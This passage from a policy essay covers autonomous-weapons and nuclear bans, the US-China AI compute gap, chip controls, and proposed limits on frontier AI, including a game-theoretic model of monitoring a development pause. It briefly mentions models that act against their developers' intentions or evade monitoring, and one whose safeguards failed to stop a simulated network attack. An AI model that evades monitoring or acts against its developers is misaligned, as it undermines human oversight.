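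South Korea, like Japan, Turkey and Britain, resisted binding rules. It has fewer young men to conscript each year and a heavily armed border to guard, so it has a practical reason to want machines that can replace soldiers. Autonomous weapons could offset the North's larger army or add to the South's existing lead in equipment. North Korea voted against the October resolution, which put the two rivals on the same side, as they had been on landmines.

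Bot Mutiny also lists France and Germany among the states that resisted a binding law. But Article 36, a British disarmament group, reports that both countries, along with 12 other NATO members, had declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. Both accounts may be right, because a government can want talks and still prefer a non-binding result.

Whether a state is developing autonomous weapons seems to predict its position on restricting them better than whether it is weak. Human Rights Watch lists China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as heavy investors in these weapons. All but China opposed or resisted binding rules in 2026. China abstained in October, and in November said it was willing to accept a protocol. In 2018 it had said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Such a ban would let it keep up with the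 United States. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) similarly attributes the reluctance to "countries that have the technology".

This doesn't settle whether the weapons favor the strong. A state may invest in them because it is rich or because it is short of soldiers. The term also covers very different machines. An autonomous fighter aircraft probably widens the gap between a rich air force and a poor one, but cheap drones with targeting software could help a weaker army, as piloted drones have helped Ukraine.

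### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Supporters of a nuclear ban faced the same problem with vetoes, so they left the consensus forums. The General Assembly called a conference that could decide by majority, and on July 7, 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all of America's allies.

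The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. Its members may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another state's weapons, or help anyone else do these things. Most members gave up nothing by joining, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred them from having nuclear weapons. They wanted to make these weapons as disreputable as chemical ones and to put pressure on the states that still have them.

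An American ally would give up more by joining, since it would have to stop relying on American nuclear weapons for its defense. No NATO member has joined. Estonia's refusal shows why a weak state might object even to a ban that also disarmed its rival. Such a ban would remove Russia's nuclear weapons, but also the American ones that offset Russia's larger army. Estonia relies on the American arsenal as an equalizer, so its refusal fits the narrow hypothesis.

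Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, when it belonged to no alliance but cooperated closely with NATO. It accepted the humanitarian case for a ban but did not want to risk its military ties, so it decided in 2019 not to join the treaty. It joined NATO in 2024.

The Philippines is an exception. It joined the ban in 2021, although it has a defense treaty with the United States and a maritime dispute with China, which has nuclear weapons.

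### Three explanations

Weaker states might ask for a ban because the technology widens the gap between them and their rivals. Or they might ask because they would give up very little, having no stronger rival or no way to get the weapon anyway. Small states may also gain influence and a good reputation from making international law, which takes skilled diplomats rather than a large army. All three explanations predict that Ireland will support a ban, so its support doesn't help us choose between them. States that support some bans and refuse others are more informative.

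| State | Main rival or threat | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban | Binding rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Mexico | None | Joined | Joined | Leading supporters |
| Belgium | Russia | Joined | Outside | Leading supporter |
| Cuba | United States | Outside | Joined | Supports |
| Pakistan | India | Outside | Outside | Supports |
| Ukraine | Russia | Joined, but tried to suspend it | Outside | Willing to accept a protocol |
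| South Korea | North Korea | Outside | Outside | Resists |
| North Korea | United States, South Korea | Outside | Outside | Voted against talks |

Reputation can't be the whole explanation. Belgium was among the first countries to outlaw landmines and cluster munitions at home, and it is one of the seven states leading the campaign on autonomous weapons. Joining the nuclear ban would look equally principled, but Belgium hasn't joined. It hosts American nuclear weapons and relies on NATO's nuclear protection. Governments seem to care most about a good reputation when a ban requires them to give up little.

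The idea that supporters of a ban face no stronger rival fits Ireland, Mexico and most of Latin America, but not Pakistan, Cuba or Vietnam. Vietnam, which has fought a war with China, joined the nuclear ban but not the landmine treaty. The related claim that supporters give up little fits better. Vietnam and Cuba had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they gave up almost nothing by joining the newer treaty. Both kept their landmines, which might help them resist an invasion.

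Pakistan provides the best evidence that governments care about which side a technology favors. It faces the same rival for every weapon in the table, so the presence or absence of a threat can't explain why it treats the weapons differently. If Pakistan mainly wanted a better reputation, it could have gained more by joining the landmine treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons is also unlikely to be a trivial sacrifice for Pakistan, which builds and buys armed drones and used them against India in 2025.

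In the worked bargaining example, a ban on a gap-widening weapon helped the weaker state and hurt the stronger one. If autonomous weapons widen the gap, the example predicts Pakistan's support for a ban and the United States' opposition. It predicts that Ireland will be indifferent, because Ireland has no disputed prize to lose. Even a small gain in reputation, worth 1 on the same scale, would then be enough for Ireland to support a ban. A state that stood to lose 10 from a ban on an equalizer would need a reputational gain ten times as large to offset the loss. This may be why states without rivals lead so many of these campaigns, although the technology threatens them less than it threatens Pakistan.

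The example also assumes that the ban binds both rivals. Pakistan has so far risked almost nothing by supporting a treaty that it could expect others to block. If supporters now negotiate one outside the CCW, as Løvold thinks they will have to, India could stay out. Pakistan would then have to decide whether to give up its own autonomous weapons while India kept developing them. It faced a similar choice with landmines and refused to give them up.

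## Does advanced AI narrow or widen the gap between states?

Some states build frontier AI, and many more use models built by others. Building frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute, most of which is in the United States. Using AI takes far less, and anyone can download models only some months behind the best. Whether AI helps the weaker side of a rivalry therefore depends a lot on how much of AI's military value comes from having the newest model or the most compute to run it.

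### Who can build frontier AI?

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share is still growing and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker types. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have around 15 percent of the world's compute in 2031 and Europe around 5 percent.

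These shares show where the chips are, not who controls them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a data center in Europe or Asia may belong to a company under US jurisdiction. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where they produce. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland is linked to only one. Production in Vietnam is linked to four, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Hosting a company's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government control.

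The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. But developers spend much more on experiments than on the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. Costs have risen since. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That presumably includes the cost of serving customers, but at that rate the bill would be almost $40 billion a year, more than all but about fifteen countries spend on their armed forces.

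### How far behind are Chinese models?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index came from the United States. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and cost 40 percent less than one of Anthropic's leading models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

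British and American government testers then found a wide gap in hacking ability between the best American models and Kimi K3. They gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and checked whether it could use each one to take control of a target. The best American models succeeded with 20 on average, and Kimi K3 with none, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

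Estimates from later in the year also seem to conflict. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. Public test scores also tend to overstate the ability of trailing models, since developers can train for the questions. A lag of roughly four to nine months seems a fair estimate overall, with a shorter lag in some kinds of coding.

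China's progress also doesn't depend on a single company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

### Using AI that others have built

Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't take it back. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

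Prices have fallen quickly too. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that running a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents two years later. Models also need less hardware for the same results. For example, OLMo 3.1 Think matches the American model Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (Stanford HAI, 2026).

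Copying methods takes less compute than discovering them. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute went on finding out what works, a follower who learned the answer could in principle skip most of that work. One common way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation has limits, though, because companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves the copy few such answers to learn from. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at coding.

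Smaller states already use AI in war. In Ukraine, a system called OCHI collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, and by the end of 2024 it held about two million hours of footage that developers can use to train software. Few richer countries have anything comparable. Ukraine also uses AI to translate intercepted Russian radio traffic and to steer drones through jamming. But a small state isn't always the weaker side. Israel, which was much stronger than Hamas, used AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza.

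Hacking could be a better opportunity for weaker states because it requires skilled people more than expensive equipment. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one was defending the simulated network, and the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. But Kimi K3 is free to download, and its safeguards did not stop it from attacking. A government with few skilled hackers could run many copies and would need only some of them to succeed.

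States that rent AI from a foreign company can lose access to it. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Downloaded models avoid this risk, but the state still needs chips to run them.

### Equalizing or gap-widening?

The argument that AI narrows the gap between states starts from this record of fast copying. If a weak state can get a model nearly as good as its rival's within a year, at low cost, the rival gains only a short lead from its spending. AI may also substitute for skilled workers who are scarcer in weak states, such as programmers, translators and intelligence analysts. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that if civilian companies drive progress in AI, military uses will probably spread quickly and leave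 the first adopter with little lasting advantage.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a related reason to doubt the importance of being first. Ding finds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general technology through their whole economy, and that these countries often hadn't led in inventing it. This doesn't necessarily favor poor states, because spreading a technology takes engineers, reliable electricity and competent institutions.

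People who expect AI to concentrate power point out that two states with the same model can have different amounts of AI. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. It could also use the extra compute to improve its models, which might speed up research on the next ones.

The same lag in months can also mean a small or a large gap in ability, depending on how fast ability grows. If the relevant ability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as a state *L* months behind. With a seven-month lag, the leader is twice as capable when ability doubles every seven months, four times as capable when it doubles every three and a half, and 128 times as capable when it doubles every month. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, a lagging state could stay the same number of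 months behind and still fall far behind in power. Nobody knows how well this measure of ability would translate into military strength, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

A third view is that AI narrows the gap between states in everyday applications but concentrates power at the frontier. The best reason for this view is that some military tasks need only a limited amount of AI, while others always benefit from more. For example, an army that wants to translate every enemy radio message needs enough compute to keep up with the messages, and any more is useless. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million AI agents at once. A state with 0.1 percent of that capacity could run 33,000, probably more than the number of analysts in most small countries' intelligence services.

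Weapons research is different, because the side with more compute can test more designs, and there is no obvious point at which more compute stops helping. The same may be true of cyberattacks, where attackers search for flaws and defenders try to find them first.

This third view seems the most plausible for now, but it has two weaknesses. When both armies in a war use the same free model, the stronger one may keep its relative advantage, as with copied drones. The prediction that AI will narrow the gap also depends on someone continuing to publish good models. If Chinese companies stopped doing so, many states would have to rent models from American companies.

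Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these views.

- *The lag during faster progress.* If AI speeds up research and followers still trail by seven months, power is concentrating. If the lag shrinks along with the time it takes ability to double, the gap is stable.
- *Contests with unequal compute.* Testers could give two teams the same model, give one of them ten times the compute, and have them attack and defend a network. If the better-supplied team rarely won, the American lead in chips would matter less than it appears to.
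- *Unreleased models.* Public comparisons miss any model that a company or government keeps for itself. If leading developers held back their best models for a year or more, the real lag would be longer than the published one.
- *Results in war.* It would be informative if an army with an older model held its own against one with a newer model. Ukraine and Russia are a poor test, since neither builds frontier AI and both use many other new weapons.

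So far there is reasonable evidence only on the lag, and it had no clear trend between 2023 and 2025.

### Three positions among the states behind

| Position | Examples | What they have | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind the leader | China | Dozens of model developers, a chip industry, most of the rare earths | Foreign chips and memory |
| Money but few chips | Britain, France, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Capital, and either researchers or cheap energy | American chips and often American cloud companies |
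| Dependent on imports | Bolivia, Kenya, Vietnam | In some cases minerals or assembly plants | Foreign chips, models and often data centers |

Military rank does not reliably predict these positions. Russia has no frontier model and little legal access to advanced chips, while some smaller economies supply things that even the leader needs. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Liu and Turobov compared such positions with 117 policy documents and found that some governments omit their existing strengths from their strategies. These governments may enter negotiations underestimating what they can withhold.

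### Chip controls and China's response

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US president's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying China was using such chips to build military systems. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance.

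The controls have limited how many chips China gets, but there are ways around them. Epoch AI estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought in as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies can also generally rent advanced chips in other countries without breaking US rules.

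China's own chips are not yet a substitute for foreign ones. Epoch AI expects China's main producer, Huawei, to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable memory and, by Epoch AI's estimate, would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of about 100 to one.

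In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations objected that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China was less eager to buy than this suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. It is hard to comply with both rules. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports.

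China therefore seems to value independence from American suppliers more than catching up as quickly as possible. This makes sense if China expects the United States to cut off sales again, which is another example of the commitment problem.

China has leverage of its own, since it holds about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use also come from China. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths that covered some uses in advanced chips, then suspended them the next month under a trade truce. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

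China's objections to these controls are little evidence of whether it would refuse a limit that bound both sides. The controls restrict only the buyer, as the rules on drone exports do, so we would expect China to object whether AI narrows the gap or widens it.

### The American plan to rank countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration, in its final days, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule that sorted the world's countries by access to AI chips.

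- Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Finland, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A country could double this by signing an agreement with the United States, and companies that met American security standards could buy more.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy almost none.

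Fifty thousand chips is only about 0.3 percent of the world's total, which Stanford HAI estimates at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The rule also put Finland in the top group but not Estonia or Poland, although all three are NATO allies that fear Russia. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU would be good for American security.

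The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and other American companies had also lobbied against it, so the complaints of lagging states were only part of the reason. The administration then made separate deals, including one for a very large data center complex in the United Arab Emirates. Countries with money to invest benefited from the change. A poor country with little to offer may have lost something, since the rule guaranteed it the right to apply for chips up to a known limit.

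### What China and developing states have asked for

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back. It also said AI should always remain under human control and called for testing AI systems according to their risk. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Neither proposal included a cap on compute or capability.

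China's support for human control and risk testing suggests that it doesn't object to every rule. But its stated principles would be hard to reconcile with a cap that froze the American lead. China also clearly benefits from presenting itself as the champion of countries that the United States has excluded, so its proposals may reflect its diplomacy more than what it would accept in private talks.

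Developing states have made similar complaints. In the Havana Declaration of September 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that works with China, rejected "technological monopolies" that hinder their development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that AI governance should also ensure access for all, especially for poorer countries that lack compute, talent and data.

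Others object to being left out of the negotiations. A UN advisory body examined seven major international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Only seven countries, all rich, were party to all seven.

The leading state has also resisted global rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China and India supported. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

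### Two different objections

Governments that are behind in a technology often make two complaints together about limits on it. They say that a limit would take away their chance to catch up, and that the states ahead would write it. These complaints need different remedies. A real part in the negotiations might satisfy a government that objects to who writes the limit, even if the text stayed the same. It would not satisfy a government worried about catching up, which would refuse a cap that froze the present order even if it had helped to draft it.

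| Proposal | Would it limit catching up? | Did those ahead write it? |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | Yes | Yes |
| US country ranking (withdrawn) | Yes, for most countries | Yes |
| China's 2023 initiative | No | Partly, since China is ahead of everyone except the United States |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Not as announced | Partly |

The complaint that a cap would stop states from catching up should matter most to China, which is months behind, and to a few middle powers that might still build frontier models. Bolivia has no realistic prospect of building one, with or without a cap. States like it have more reason to worry about losing access to the models that others build, or about rules that their governments had no say in.

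The British plan helps separate the complaints because it mainly raises the question of who writes the rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check on developers; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

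None of the guardrails would cap compute or capability, so a lagging state could sign and still try to catch up. Two of them could still become restrictive. A rule that keeps AI away from bad actors might justify limits on open-weight models, which many lagging states rely on. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and a rule against that would first bind whoever was closest to doing it, which is currently the leading state.

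*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. It has some claim to the role because, like other middle powers, it depends on American chips and cloud companies. But its AI Security Institute is preparing the standards for discussion, works closely with its American counterpart and tests models from American companies. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help them judge the standards but would not give them a vote. China, India and Brazil are in the G20 and can bargain over the text themselves. Most African states would have to rely on South Africa and the African Union to speak for them.

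Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. If those two settled the terms first, the compact would be much more likely to restrain frontier AI, but almost every other government would have good reason to complain about who wrote it.

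## What would a cap on compute or capability do to a state that is behind?

A cap can protect a lagging state or lock in its disadvantage, depending on the level negotiators choose and on what would have happened without a cap. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading state has 10 units of compute and a lagging state has 2. The real American lead over China is somewhat larger than this.

| Cap | Leading state | Lagging state | Ratio |
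|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Keeps 10 | Keeps 2 | 5:1 |
| Halve both | Gives up 5, keeps 5 | Gives up 1, keeps 1 | 5:1 |
| Equal ceiling of 2 | Gives up 8, keeps 2 | Keeps 2 | 1:1 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | Keeps 10 | Keeps 2 and may grow to 10 | 5:1 at first, 1:1 at best |

Under the freeze, both states keep their existing chips but lose the growth they were planning. If they would otherwise have reached 40 and 20 units in two years, the freeze holds the lagging state at a fifth of its rival's compute when it could have had half. If they would have reached 40 and 4, the freeze keeps the lagging state from falling to a tenth, much as the limit on battleships spared Japan a race it expected to lose. The American share of new compute has been rising, so on recent trends China might do better under a freeze than without one, though a Chinese government that expected its own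 chip industry to catch up would disagree.

Halving both states' compute can hurt the lagging state more, even though the ratio between them stays the same. If it takes 1.5 units to process all the intelligence a state collects, the leading state can still do it after the cut and the lagging state no longer can.

The equal ceiling of 2 is the best of the four for the lagging state, but the leading state has little reason to accept it without a very large concession. A ceiling of 10 would only prevent the leading state from growing further. It also helps the lagging state less than it seems to, because that state still has to buy or build 8 more units to reach the ceiling. If it can't afford them or can't find a seller, it stays at 2.

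### Equal models, unequal numbers

A ceiling on capability stops the leading state first. The lagging state can keep improving its models and may eventually match the leader's. But the state with more compute can still run more copies. If the leading state has 10 units of compute, the lagging state has 2, and each copy needs a thousandth of a unit, the leading state can run 10,000 copies and the lagging state only 2,000. The extra copies would probably help most with weapons research and hacking.

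The leading state would also keep the means for a faster breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead before others can respond. A lagging state might therefore want caps on both compute and capability, while the leading state would prefer a cap on capability alone.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and an AI company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance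 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

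Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

- *Loss misses later training.* After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the scores Kaplan cited. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
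- *Companies could manipulate it.* A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text.
- *It would push companies toward reinforcement learning.* Kaplan thinks this stage may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions.

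Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and co-authors similarly think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

The proposed perplexity limit would bind the leading American companies first, so developers elsewhere could use the time to catch up. For the same reason, the American companies would want Chinese ones to accept the limit too. If competition then moved to reinforcement learning, the state with more chips would probably keep much of its advantage, because reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute.

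A ceiling on the compute used in a single training run might do even less to slow the leaders. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At typical efficiency, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in a little over three months. A ceiling at that level would not have stopped most of these models, and China has enough chips to reach it. Lagging states have a harder time matching the compute that leading companies use for experiments.

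*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes directly limiting the compute used for capability research. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to this research from 66 percent to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. If both states in the worked example did this, their research compute would fall from 6.6 and 1.32 units to 2 and 0.4, and the ratio would still be 5:1. If only the leading state did it, the ratio would fall to about 1.5:1. This limit should be easier on states that only import AI, because companies could keep serving them.

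### Plan A

The proposals above are mainly for companies, but Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a proposed agreement between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, calls it a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

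If China were still behind in 2035, a pause that stopped both countries where they stood would keep it behind for five years, while one that set a common ceiling would let it catch up. The leading state would have its own objections. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who drafted a similar treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledge that it would cede the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, but they still prefer it to a race.

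### How long would the lagging state need to catch up?

A government that pauses has to know whether it could respond in time if its rival secretly carried on. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of this problem and treats Plan A as an agreement that has to pass its test. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts with a leading state that stops development while a lagging state continues. The lagging state advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leading state. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up in

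*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

- *T*\* is the catch-up time in months.
- *G* is the gap in capability when the leading state stops.
- *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the lagging state closes each month by learning from its rival.
- *a* is the speed of the lagging state's own research.
- *u* compares the two sources of progress at the moment the leading state stops. If *u* is 4, the lagging state is learning from its rival four times as fast as it advances through its own research.

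Suppose the leading state stops when it is 100 points ahead, and the lagging state closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month by learning from it and another 3.4 points through its own research. The lagging state starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, which makes the gap look like a six-month lag. But as the gap shrinks, there is less to learn from the leading state. At 50 points, learning closes only 6.6 points a month. The formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months, twice the apparent lag.

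Gan takes this lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much of a lagging state's progress comes from its rival. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, implies that the share is 81 percent at the start.

If both states pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles when compute quadruples, so research speed doubles every year. A lagging state that cheats one year into the pause therefore has twice the research speed it had at the start. In the simple formula, *a* rises from 3.4 to 6.8, *u* falls by half, and the catch-up time drops from 12 months to about 8.2. The fuller version gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

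The response window, the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before the lead becomes decisive, shrinks in the same way. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither state had broken a rule in between.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both states would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk. Each state chooses to pause or advance. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each state and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. States split control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

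| What happens | Calculation | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond (*B*) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances (*W*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating while the other kept to the pause. If inspectors catch a violation in time, the other state restarts its program and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because a state that stays paused while the other cheats gets only 0.6.

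A state that keeps the agreement is 1.5 better off than in a race, and one that cheats successfully is 2.2 better off. It therefore complies if its chance of escaping detection is no more than 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching it within the response window, which may sound surprisingly low. (It is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but if a government cheated anyway, it would still succeed about two times in three.)

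The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach that 32 percent. If *w* is the window in months and *η* is the cost to each state of monitoring intense enough to produce one finding a month on average, an agreement is possible only if, for both states,

*η* × ln[(*B* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ *C* − *R*.

The left side is the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating, and the right side is what a state gains from cooperating. Gan sets *η* at 27, so the cost is about 10.3 divided by the window in months. With a 12-month window, monitoring costs each state 0.86, which is less than its gain of 1.5. After two years, the window is 5.7 months and the cost is 1.8, which exceeds the gain. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months. The lagging state's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, so in this example cooperation can be sustained until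 then.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but on these numbers its monitoring would stop being worthwhile in the second year unless the agreement included terms that slowed the decline. The comparison is loose, though, because Gan simulates a three-year pause that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's pause would begin at a higher capability level.

### What moves the date

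The date depends heavily on how alike the rivals are and on what each expects from a race.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Lagging state gets 41 percent of its initial progress from its rival, not 81 percent | 2.5 |
| Lagging state has as much compute as its rival | Never |
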